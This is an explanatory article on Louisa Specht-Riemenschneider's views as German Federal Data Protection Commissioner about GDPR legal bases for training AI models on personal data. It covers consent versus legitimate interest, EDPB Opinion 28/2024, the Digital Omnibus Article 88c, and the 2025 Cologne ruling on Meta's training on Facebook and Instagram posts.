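# Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider on GDPR legal bases for training AI models on personal data

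## Her office and the law she was interpreting

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider is a German legal scholar who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from 3 September 2024 until late September 2026. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority. During her term, European regulators, courts and companies disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law in force since 2018, allows AI models to be trained on personal data without the agreement of the people concerned, and on what conditions. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name in a news article, a holiday photo on Instagram or a complaint in a forum under a traceable nickname.

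The GDPR has no article on AI training. In the BfDI's *33. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2025), her first annual report, Specht-Riemenschneider recommended that lawmakers create a legal basis for it. Until they did, she had to work from general rules that legislators adopted in 2016, years before the first commercial chatbots built on large language models.

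She came to the office from the University of Bonn, where she had held a chair covering data economy law, data protection and artificial intelligence since 2018 (ECONtribute, *Cluster Member Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider Becomes Federal Data Protection Commissioner*, 2024). Her official biography, the BfDI's *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*, lists earlier professorships in Cologne and Passau and the directorship of a Bonn centre for the use of medical data. She also chaired the SVRV, an expert council that advises the consumer protection ministry (SVRV, 2024). In *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, an article for the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) counted her among the advocates of innovation-friendly data protection and found her more willing to compromise on digital health than her predecessor, Ulrich Kelber.

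The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, elected her on 16 May 2024. On the day she took office, she named health, artificial intelligence and security as the three subjects of her term. In the press release, BfDI (2024), she promised to mark red lines clearly and to offer "a corridor of the possible" short of those lines. She also said she would "campaign vehemently against unlawful data processing". Both promises bear on AI training, where a regulator can put as much effort into explaining lawful practice to companies as into stopping unlawful practice.

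The Federal Data Protection Act sets a term of five years, but she served only two. "I need time to recover fully", she explained in heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation*, and she stayed until parliament had found a successor. On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag elected Moritz Hennemann, a law professor from Freiburg with whom she had published several times, by 391 votes to 122 with 77 abstentions. Hennemann took over at the end of September. *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that at his first press conference he welcomed reform of the GDPR and hoped it would clear up the legal uncertainty around AI training.

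### What the BfDI could and could not order

The BfDI supervises federal bodies and telecommunications firms. For 2024, it reported inspections of the federal police, the domestic intelligence service, statutory health insurers, telephone companies and the German embassy in London. Specht-Riemenschneider complained that she lacked effective means to make the federal police comply and asked parliament for corrective powers over the intelligence services.

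Most private companies answer to the data protection authorities of Germany's federal states, as Hennemann reminded journalists at the press conference. A Munich start-up that trains a chatbot on scraped web pages therefore deals with a Bavarian regulator, whereas a telephone company that trained a customer-service model on its own call records would have dealt with Specht-Riemenschneider. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took power in 2025 wanted to centralise the supervision of companies and make the BfDI a commissioner for data use, according to heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*. Specht-Riemenschneider favoured moving the supervision of companies to her authority, but the states and their regulators opposed it. The plan had not been carried out by October 2026.

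A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, so the decisive regulator for the largest technology companies is often not German. For Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, it is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (Irish DPC), as The Brussels Times' *Personal data* explains. Other national authorities can object to the Irish DPC's draft decisions. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), their joint EU body, settles the matter with a decision that binds the Irish DPC. The Irish DPC challenged three such decisions before an EU court in Luxembourg and lost.

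So although Specht-Riemenschneider criticised Meta's use of its users' posts for AI training, she could not forbid it. She could argue against it in public and inside the joint bodies. She had some influence there because the Federal Data Protection Act makes the BfDI Germany's joint representative on the EDPB. But she could not vote simply as she chose, because the same act obliges the BfDI to work out a common German position with the state authorities first.

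### Why training falls under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data. Article 4(2) defines processing broadly enough to cover almost anything a computer can do with such data, including collecting, storing, altering, using and deleting them.

Training a model involves several of these operations. A developer first gathers text or images from its own users or elsewhere, often by web scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages. The developer then cleans and sorts the material. During training itself, a program runs the material through a neural network, a large web of connected calculations, and adjusts the numerical weights of the connections until the outputs are close to the ones wanted. If the material includes a local politician's biography or a teenager's posts, the developer has collected, stored and used personal data, even if it only wanted to teach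 the model German grammar.

The EDPB shares this reading. Its 2024 opinion on AI models, *Stellungnahme 28/2024 zu gewissen Datenschutzaspekten der Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten*, treats collecting personal training data, preparing them and training the model as parts of a model's "development", separate from its later use, or "deployment". The board's 2026 draft guidelines apply the GDPR to scraping whenever it picks up personal data, and *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that scraping the internet almost always will. A company needs a justification for the training even if nothing about any individual remains in the finished model.

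### Consent, legitimate interest and the rights of the people concerned

That justification has to come from one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must be able to show that at least one applies. The EDPB stressed in the opinion that the law does not rank them. Four of the six (a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests and a public task) seldom suit a private company that trains on the writings of strangers, so the argument over AI training is mostly about the other two, consent and legitimate interest. A bicycle shop has to deal with both, and with the rights that go with them, on a scale that is easier to picture.

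Article 4(11) of the GDPR, quoted in CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta's challenge to EDPB's 'consent or pay' opinion*, defines **consent** as agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". A customer who ticks an empty box to receive a shop's newsletter has consented only to the newsletter and can withdraw that consent at any time. A developer that scrapes millions of websites has no practical way to ask everyone whose name appears on them for consent. A social network can ask its users when they log in, so Meta has a real choice between consent and legitimate interest that a scraper does not.

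**Legitimate interest** does not require the person's agreement. A shop may put a camera over its till after two burglaries because it has a lawful aim, the camera is necessary for that aim, and the customers' interest in not being filmed for a minute does not outweigh it. A camera in the changing room would fail this three-step test. AI developers have to pass the same test, and the EDPB spent much of its opinion explaining how.

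**Article 9** prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. If a customer writes on an order form that she needs both brakes on the left handlebar because of a stroke, the shop holds health data. It then needs her explicit consent or another exception, in addition to an ordinary legal basis.

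This rule is awkward for training data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Data that people have manifestly made public themselves are exempt, but the court required evidence that the person had meant, by a clear act, to make the data accessible to everyone, so a post being visible online is not enough. Taken literally, the ruling would make almost every large collection of forum posts unusable without such an exception, since at least one post is bound to mention an illness. The EDPB's July 2026 guidelines, which the board adopted as a draft for consultation, are more lenient. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* interprets them as tolerating sensitive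 data that a scraper picks up incidentally, provided that the developer can demonstrate concrete safeguards before, during and after training.

The **right to object**, in Article 21, lets people challenge the use of their data when it is based on legitimate interest. Suppose the shop relies on legitimate interest to post photos of its Saturday rides on its website. A rider who is hiding from a violent former partner can object, and the shop must then take the photos down unless it can show compelling reasons that override the rider's interests, or needs the photos for a legal claim. Lawyers call a system an "opt-out" if it uses everyone's data except that of people who object. Individuals then have to learn of the plan and object in time, whereas a company that relies on consent has to get it from them first.

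The **right to erasure**, in Article 17, lets people demand the deletion of their data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent or the processing was unlawful. Someone who cancels the shop's newsletter can have their email address deleted, though the shop keeps old invoices because tax law requires it. The EDPB noted that authorities can also order deletion without waiting for a request. The shop only has to remove a line from a customer list, but erasure is much harder to apply to a language model, which has no such list.

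### Opinion 28/2024

On 4 September 2024, the day after Specht-Riemenschneider took office, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI models. The DPC (2024) explained that it was the lead authority for many of the world's largest technology companies and was handling many AI-related complaints. It told the board that the national authorities had not yet reached a common position.

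The Irish DPC asked four questions. The first was whether a finished model trained on personal data is always "anonymous", meaning that it falls outside the definition of personal data, and if not, under what circumstances it might be. The second and third were how a company that relies on legitimate interest can show that this legal basis is appropriate for developing a model and for using it. In these two questions, the DPC distinguished between data that a company collects from its own users and data that it obtains from third parties or by scraping. The fourth was what follows for the later use of a model if the company had no right to train it on the data.

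None of the four questions covered when a company needs consent, so the board examined whether legitimate interest can support AI training, not whether consent would be the better choice for a given company. It also set aside several other matters, including sensitive data under Article 9 and when a company may reuse old data for a new purpose. These are large gaps, and both affect a social network that wants to train on years of its users' posts.

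The law allows the EDPB eight weeks for an opinion of this kind, and the chair extended the deadline because the subject was difficult. The board held an event for outside stakeholders and consulted the EU's AI Office. It adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024, as the law firm Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data* confirms. The 2 December date on the cover of the German translation is a misprint. The EDPB presented the opinion on 18 December as guidance for case-by-case analysis.

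The EDPB opinion has limited legal weight. The board addressed it to the supervisory authorities, which should give it the closest attention when they investigate, and did not change companies' duties under the GDPR. Meta sued over another EDPB opinion, on platforms that make users choose between consenting to targeted advertising and paying a fee, but the EU's General Court rejected the action in April 2025. The court held that the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties", as quoted in MLex's *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected* (2025). Meta appealed on 10 July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). By contrast, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) allowed WhatsApp to challenge one of the board's decisions in disputes between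 authorities, because the decision affected the company directly.

Critics think the opinions have more effect than their formal status suggests. Barczentewicz complains in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* that the board issues guidance that is non-binding in theory but "easily becomes the law in action". The objection has some force, because the authorities that receive an opinion can also fine companies, and under Article 65 of the GDPR, if one of them departs from an opinion, another can bring the matter back to the board for a binding decision. But it has less force for Opinion 28/2024 than for a text with firm rules. The board left most of its answers to the circumstances of each case, so two authorities can follow the opinion faithfully and still reach different results.

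The board adopted more detailed guidelines on anonymisation and on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026, less than three months before Specht-Riemenschneider left office. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, announced them in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). For most of her term, the December 2024 opinion was the main common European text on AI training that she could argue from.

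## Legitimate interest and her call for legislation

Specht-Riemenschneider accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for AI training, on the terms of Opinion 28/2024, but she did not think a case-by-case test could settle the matter permanently. A developer must meet all three conditions of the test and document how it did so. A supervisory authority then checks the reasoning.

### The three-step test

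The developer first has to name its interest. The EDPB (2024) accepts an interest that is lawful, precisely described, and real and present, not speculative. Its examples are building a conversational agent to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. An ordinary commercial chatbot therefore meets this test, but a plan to collect data now and find a use for them later does not. "Lawful" also covers rules outside data protection, and the board mentions intellectual property rights and the practices banned by the AI Act. A developer who trains on pirated novels may therefore fail at this step, before the novelists' privacy is considered.

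The training must also be necessary for that interest. An authority asks whether the processing serves the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do. If the developer can achieve its aim with a model that involves no personal data, it must not use personal data. If it does need some, the amount must be proportionate. A telephone company that wants software to sort complaints into billing problems and network faults would have trouble justifying using every call recording since 2015.

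The opinion is less clear about how good the alternative has to be. In the body, the board refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought it enough for the alternative to "perform adequately". If a model trained on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) turned out slightly worse than one trained on real records, the Advocate General's standard would still rule out using the real records, but the board's own wording would not.

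The answer may also depend on whether the developer has a direct relationship with the people concerned. The board cites a 2024 judgment about the Dutch tennis federation, which had sold its members' data to sponsors. The Court of Justice pointed out that the federation could have asked its members beforehand, which a developer who scrapes data cannot do.

The last step is to balance the developer's interest against the interests and fundamental rights of the people in the data. The board includes among these the wish to control one's own data, the right to private life and freedom of expression, since people may censor themselves if they know that anything they post could end up in a training set. It treats financial and location data as potentially serious even though Article 9 does not cover them. People's interests weigh more heavily when many people are affected, when there is a lot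 of data about each of them, when children are among them or when several datasets are combined. The board also considers a model's benefits to people, such as better access to healthcare or education.

Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used to train AI. The EDPB looks at whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, what relationship the person has with the developer, and whether the person knows the data are online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy does not necessarily create such an expectation.

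Extra safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favor when it would otherwise go against them. The board suggests masking names, excluding risky sources, respecting site owners' signals that they refuse scraping, leaving some time between collection and training, and letting people opt out without giving reasons. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

### A qualified yes

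In her keynote at the 2025 Data Protection Congress in Berlin, Specht-Riemenschneider endorsed the board's view that legitimate interest can support training if a careful balancing of interests comes first. Heise online's *BfDI* notes that eBay and the medical booking platform Doctolib were already training on personal data by then, and that data protection experts doubted this met the GDPR's requirements.

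She repeated her agreement in May 2025 at re:publica, an internet conference in Berlin, but distinguished between purposes. She agreed with her fellow regulators on research interests such as curing people, according to heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"*, but her assessment was different when a company wanted to earn money with user data.

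The existing test only partly supports that distinction. The balancing takes benefits to people into account, so a model for cancer research starts with an advantage over an advertising tool. But the Court of Justice accepted in the tennis case that a commercial interest can also be legitimate, and the board's first example of a legitimate interest is a chatbot. The GDPR does not currently divide AI training into permitted and prohibited kinds by purpose.

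She was more doubtful about models trained on data from third parties. She warned the news agency dts that developers often struggle to find a legal basis for using such data, because they frequently cannot obtain consent and the balancing of interests does not always favour them. osna.fm's *German Data Protection Authority Warns Over AI Training Using Third-Party Data*, which reports these remarks, is undated and mostly paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of her exact words. The substance fits the opinion, though, because a developer that has no contact with the people in its data will find it harder to show that they expected the training. She also called for a European debate about which uses to allow, and contrasted AI that improves therapies with AI that monitors employees.

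### Why she wanted a statute

Specht-Riemenschneider had already recommended a statutory basis for AI training in her first annual report. At the Data Protection Congress, she said cautiously that "tangible criteria" for permissible training would be a good idea if EU lawmakers decided to reopen the GDPR, and she mentioned a separate AI data protection regulation as one of the proposals in circulation. She was more insistent at re:publica, where she said of companies that build AI with user data, "There must be legal requirements for this". She asked for a "legislative decision" on whether to allow practices like Meta's, which in her view required consent at least for data already collected.

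Her argument was partly about who should decide. The balancing test leaves the first decision to the company that wants the data, and an authority or a court reviews it later, possibly after the training has finished. Speaking about online tracking in the same discussion, she complained that regulators step in too late in 99 percent of cases, though she did not mean the figure as a statistic. The problem is at least as serious for AI training, because the data is so difficult to erase afterwards.

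In October 2025, Specht-Riemenschneider (2025) set out a broader theory in *Eine deutsche Datengesetzgebung der Zukunft*, a set of slides for the annual conference of GRUR, Germany's association for intellectual property law. The slides bear her name but give a member of her staff as the contact, so some of the phrasing may not be hers. The first thesis is that data protection law in its present form does not achieve its aim of informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to decide what happens to one's own data. She argued that the law on the data economy also fails to achieve its aim of making data easier to use. She attributed both failures to markets that do not work and laws that do too little to correct them. The market failures she listed include unequal information, high transaction costs, people's limited rationality, weak competition, network effects and externalities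 (effects on people outside the bargain).

A social network illustrates the problem, though the slides do not work through an example. Users do not know what a model will do with their posts. Comparing the privacy terms of all their apps would take an evening, and they will not leave a network where their friends are. One person's photos can also reveal facts about someone who never joined. Clicking "I agree" is therefore poor evidence of what people want, and so is failing to object. This helps explain why she did not think choosing between consent and legitimate interest would be enough.

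She wanted lawmakers to decide more themselves. In her view, they should give favoured uses of data a clear legal basis combined with a right to object, ban uses that society does not want, and, where they keep consent, define what makes it a real choice. For AI training, she demanded legal bases that apply across all sectors. She listed Article 53 of the European Health Data Space regulation as one existing starting point. It sets out the purposes for which researchers and companies may reuse health data, including training algorithms. She did not blame the GDPR for holding back industry, however, and one of the slides is headed "DSGVO verhindert nicht!" ("The GDPR does not prevent!").

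### Article 88c and the Digital Omnibus

Five weeks later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would state that companies may, where appropriate, rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Hense and Wagner (2025) explain in *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, a legal opinion for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, that this would not be a new legal basis. Companies would still have to pass the test in Article 6(1)(f). The article would confirm that legitimate interest can cover AI, add some safeguards, and leave in place any EU or national law that requires consent. A related exception to Article 9 would permit some sensitive data in training sets.

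Specht-Riemenschneider commented on the package, without naming Article 88c, in the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit 2025*, her second annual report. She welcomed a clarification of the purposes for which Europe permits or forbids AI training, and under what conditions. She also wanted lawmakers to treat training for the common good differently from purely commercial training. But she criticized the procedure, because an omnibus amends many laws at once and in practice shortens the deliberations of the responsible bodies. She thought such far-reaching changes needed careful consultation and an impact assessment, and that some of the Commission's supposed clarifications, such as a new definition of personal data, altered the substance of the law.

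Article 88c is a poor match for what she had asked for. It covers both a hospital's diagnostic model and an advertising company's chatbot, and prohibits neither. Hense and Wagner call its zone of special treatment boundless because almost any processing vaguely connected to AI would fall within it. They also found that several important limits, including technical opt-out signals and people's reasonable expectations, appear only in the recitals, the non-binding explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law.

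In a joint opinion published in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered the article unnecessary. The EDPB's press release, *Digital Omnibus*, gives the reason that Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interest in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that they recommended referring to the three-step test in the article if lawmakers keep it. Specht-Riemenschneider, who represented Germany on the EDPB, disagreed with the board less than it seems, because the board objected to repeating the existing test in the statute, whereas she wanted lawmakers to make some of the decisions that the test leaves open.

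Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, writing on behalf of companies in the journal *Zeitschrift für Datenschutzrecht*, similarly concluded that Article 88c essentially confirms existing law. According to a summary of their article, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft does not address a harder problem. The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes in advance, but developers often use AI to find patterns that nobody predicted.

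Writing the rule down could still be worthwhile if it ended the legal uncertainty, as her successor Hennemann hoped. In 2025 two German appeal courts took different views of Meta's training. Hense and Wagner did not expect a quick resolution, since both cases concerned interim relief and a reference to the Court of Justice takes 17.2 months on average. They also doubt that a statute brings certainty by itself, because authorities and courts have to apply its general terms to particular cases. But they think a statute can set minimum safeguards that no authority or court may undercut, and bind every developer equally, wherever it has its headquarters. That is a stronger argument for Specht-Riemenschneider's position than certainty, and it only works if the safeguards are in the binding text.

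Hense and Wagner therefore proposed a new Article 6a as an alternative. A developer would have to prove that synthetic or anonymised data cannot serve its purpose, tell people about the specific risks before starting, take technical measures against the reproduction and identification of individuals, and obtain consent for children's data. Everyone, including people without an account, would have an unconditional right to object and a reasonable time to use it. Hense and Wagner would also delete the exception for sensitive data, because it makes processing easier to justify the more data a company collects. These conditions come closer than the Commission's draft to the tangible criteria that Specht-Riemenschneider wanted, but they do not favour training for the common good over commercial training, a distinction she kept returning to.

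### From the Council to Parliament

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, changed their position on Article 88c during 2026. Their compromise draft of 15 April left it out, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still described a compromise without the clause, but by early October the clause had returned. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

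The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The German government's main complaint was about trade secrets, which it thought the text protected too weakly, rather than AI training (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The Council's version keeps the balancing test. It also goes further than current law by extending safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. But it may give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's draft, which made that right unconditional. If the Council means Article 21 as it stands, people will have to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and their objection can still fail. Sensitive data may remain in a training set only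 if they got there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb complains of "massive loopholes for AI". That complaint does not fit the clause on legitimate interest well, since companies would still have to carry out the balancing test. It fits the exception for sensitive data better, because the Council would relax a prohibition there.

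As of December 2026, the proposal is still not law. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating with the Council and the Commission until it has done so. In early October, its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, ruled out any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative, called for real deregulation and argued that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data.

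## Objection or consent: the 2025 dispute over Meta

Specht-Riemenschneider asked for a legislative decision on AI training in the same week that Meta began training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on legitimate interest and gave users about six weeks to object. She thought Meta needed users' consent, at least for posts it already held, but the Irish Data Protection Commission had raised no final objection and a German court had just refused to stop the company.

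### A plan on hold

Meta told the Irish DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its large language model on public content from adult users in Europe. It informed the users in June and planned to start on the 26th of that month. noyb asked authorities in eleven countries to intervene.

In its activity report for 2024, the BfDI lists the questions the plan raised: whether legitimate interest covered it, whether Meta had informed people who appear in other users' posts, and which WhatsApp data Meta wanted, given that end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading the messages. The European authorities sent their questions to the Irish DPC, which forwarded them to Meta. Meta then paused the plan. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*, the Irish DPC welcomed the decision on 14 June, and Hamburg's data protection authority had supported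 the Irish intervention.

Specht-Riemenschneider describes these events in the first person, but Meta paused almost three months before she took office, so the questions that led to the pause must date from her predecessor's time. The chapter, titled "Kein KI-Training bei Meta" ("No AI training at Meta"), ends with the remark that Meta still owed the authorities a full answer. She sent the report to parliament on 10 April 2025. Four days later, Meta announced that it would soon start training after all.

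### The announcement and the Irish response

The announcement, which the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) quotes in a later judgment, covered "public content shared by adults on Meta Products" and people's interactions with Meta's AI features. Public content included profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews, activity in public groups, and photos, videos and audio from public Instagram accounts. Meta told users by email that this meant everything they had shared publicly since creating their accounts. Private messages were excluded unless someone in the chat shared them with Meta's AI.

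The law firm Loschelder (2025) told its clients that users could object until 26 May. Euronews (2025) reports that the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had warned users in April about the coming training.

Meta had revised its plan after Opinion 28/2024 and submitted it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which collected feedback from other European authorities and recommended changes. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists Meta's improvements. Users got clearer notices, more time and a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps. Meta also promised to de-identify data and filter both the training sets and the model's outputs. The DPC required a report by October on how well these measures worked.

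heise online took the statement as confirmation that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and that an opt-out was enough. The Irish DPC was more cautious than that. It mentioned that Meta had updated its legitimate interest assessment, but it did not declare the training lawful.

### The Cologne ruling

The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction on 12 May. The application challenged only the use of public posts, not the use of conversations with Meta's AI. The court heard the case on 22 May, the day after the Irish statement, and rejected the application on 23 May.

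The judges readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate. The company wanted to offer an assistant that answers in real time, helps plan holidays, drafts texts and is familiar with regional customs. Commercial interests can be legitimate, and this one was not speculative because Meta intended to start within days.

On **necessity**, Meta had to show that no less intrusive method would work equally well, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that this was more likely than not. The consumer centre suggested anonymised or synthetic data, or training only on people's interactions with Meta's AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every data point. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set conditions that no developer could meet, since legitimate interest could then never support AI training in practice. Hamburg's commissioner, whom the court heard because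 Meta has an office in the city, accepted the necessity in principle but had doubts about details such as licence plates and credit card numbers. The court thought Meta's de-identification resolved these doubts. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* gives the removal of addresses and licence plates as examples of this de-identification.

The balancing of interests was harder. The posts were already public and could be found through search engines, so the court did not expect the training to cause people much new social or professional harm. But it acknowledged that a model may reproduce personal data, that an unlimited number of people may use the model, and that Meta could remove data from it only to a limited extent. It also took into account that, although Meta tried to exclude minors' data, parents, schools and nurseries post pictures of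 children.

The court then divided the posts by date. Anyone who posted publicly from 26 June 2024 onwards had to expect AI training, because Meta had publicly announced that starting date, even though it later paused the plan. The court found no such expectation for older posts. For a long time, most people had known nothing about AI training, and it went far beyond the ordinary product improvements they might have anticipated. Hamburg's commissioner preferred 27 May 2025 as the dividing line. He also distinguished AI that merely improves an existing service from a model that anyone can use independently.

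For older posts, Meta's case therefore depended on its safeguards, especially people's ability to make posts private or to object. The court considered six weeks long enough and the objection form easy to use. It gave extra weight to Meta's interest because EU lawmakers had declared in the AI Act that Europe should lead the world in trustworthy AI. It also saw no reason to depart from the safeguards, which it said the EDPB had worked out with this project in mind. This overstates the EDPB's role, because Opinion 28/2024 contains general criteria and the Irish DPC negotiated the specific measures with Meta.

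The court admitted that people who appear in someone else's posts cannot use these safeguards themselves. It still ruled for Meta, partly because a detail that occurs only once in an enormous training set is unlikely to appear unchanged in the model's output.

The court took its boldest step on sensitive data. It was certain that the training set would contain some, which under the Court of Justice's 2023 Meta judgment could bring the whole set under the prohibition in Article 9. It held that users who mention their own illness in a public post have manifestly made that information public, but users cannot waive this protection for other people. For data about third parties, the judges relied on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition only after the person concerned had asked the operator to act. They extended this to AI developers who do not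 set out to collect sensitive data. They argued that otherwise nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large datasets, which lawmakers could not have wanted.

In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch calls this the most irritating part of the judgment and objects that the GDPR does not allow processing sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. The comparison with search engines also has a practical weakness, because a developer cannot remove a fact from a trained model nearly as easily as a search engine can remove a link after a complaint.

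The last issue was the Digital Markets Act, an EU law with additional rules for the largest platforms. It prohibits them from combining personal data from separate services without consent, and Meta wanted to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court took "combining" to mean deliberately linking data about the same person, as in an advertising profile, and did not think that mixing partly de-identified fragments from many people qualified. It conceded that some German scholars disagree and that the law is supposed to stop large platforms from exploiting the advantages of pooled data. Pesch reports that the judges had said at the hearing that the plan clearly violated the rule. She relies on two people who were present, one of them involved on the plaintiff's side. If her account is right, the judges changed their minds overnight, as judges may do after a hearing.

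### What an urgent ruling settles

The judgment is final, as Loschelder points out, but it settles only that the consumer centre could not get an interim injunction. The judges reviewed the law and the facts summarily and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. They expressly left open the possibility of referring questions about sensitive data in full proceedings, where the evidence would also have to meet a higher standard. The ruling does not bind other courts or the Irish DPC, and it does not address the use of AI conversations because the application did not cover them.

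Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), sees the court's reasoning as an important point of reference for every company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. The reasoning may be less widely useful than that, because much of it depended on the posts already being public. It offers little help to a bank that wants to train a model on its customers' emails.

### Her objections and the answers to them

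At re:publica, Specht-Riemenschneider called the Cologne decision "inappropriate" and the Irish position "misguided", at least "in this sweeping manner" (heise online's translation).

Specht-Riemenschneider's criticism of the Irish DPC fits the news reports better than the text of the DPC's statement. The regulator could reply that it had spent more than a year extracting concessions from Meta, had demanded a follow-up report and had given no general approval. But she had good reason to worry about how others would use the statement. The Cologne judges counted it in Meta's favour that the lead authority had not prohibited the training and wanted to monitor the effects first. Pesch finds it disturbing that a one-page press release that cites no GDPR provision influenced the case at all.

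The court could reply that it had carried out the careful balancing she demanded. It published its written reasons only on 27 May, the day the training began, so she may have been reacting mainly to the outcome. Either way, she disagreed with the court more about how to weigh the interests than about the test itself.

The judges also considered her distinction between research that helps to cure people and earning money with user data. They acknowledged that Meta's AI mainly served commercial purposes and not the common good, and that this could count against Meta. For recent posts, they found that users' expectations mattered more, and for older ones they pointed to Europe's ambition to lead in AI. The second answer is weaker, because a political goal of trustworthy European AI has little bearing on whether an American company should be able to use someone's holiday photos from 2012 for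 its chatbot.

Her strongest point was that Meta should need specific consent to train on data it had already collected. The court had accepted the premise of this argument, finding that people who posted before June 2024 could not have expected the training. But it thought Meta only had to inform them and let them refuse.

Meta argued that obtaining consent would be disproportionate, and the court thought the company probably could not adapt its model to the region without these data. But a consent rule would have excluded only the posts of people who refused or ignored the question, and an opt-out lets Meta keep the posts of those who ignored it. The dispute is therefore largely about what a company may infer from silence. The court admitted that average users could hardly grasp the technical background, but said that anyone in doubt could object.

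Specht-Riemenschneider did not reject opt-outs in every case, but she said that if this one stayed, users should not need half an hour to find the button. Andreas Mundt, president of the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, told the audience that he had noticed the deadline late, wanted to object "very quickly" and then spent around 30 minutes searching on Facebook. His experience does not prove that most users failed to find the button, but he was not a novice, since his office had worked with Facebook on the design of its consent dashboard after years of litigation. Mundt wanted a button that people can find without instructions.

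The court had looked at a screenshot of the objection form and a statement from Meta that the different ways of objecting worked, apart from normal error rates. The individual problems the consumer centre described did not persuade it. The Irish DPC added that users had received notifications explaining how to object. Both answers are less convincing for someone who, like Mundt, remembers the notification weeks later and has to start from the settings menu than for a user who reads it when it arrives. Specht-Riemenschneider's demand would be easy to meet, and the court's reasoning does not rule it out.

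### A photo from 2012

Suppose Anna, who still uses Facebook, posted a public photo there in 2012. It shows her friend Jonas outside a hospital, and in the caption she celebrates his first day without crutches. Jonas has never had an account.

Under the Cologne court's approach, Anna could not have expected in 2012 that her photo would be used to train AI, but Meta informed her in April 2025 and she had until 26 May to respond. Meta may use the photo unless she makes it private or objects by that date, even if she misses the email.

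Jonas gets no notification. The caption reveals information about his health, and he did not publish it, so the exception for data that people have made public themselves does not apply. The court would still let Meta use the photo until he asks for its removal from the post or the training set. He can do this only if he knows about the photo and can find someone to ask. According to Pesch, Meta had no process that let people object to the use of their data in other people's posts.

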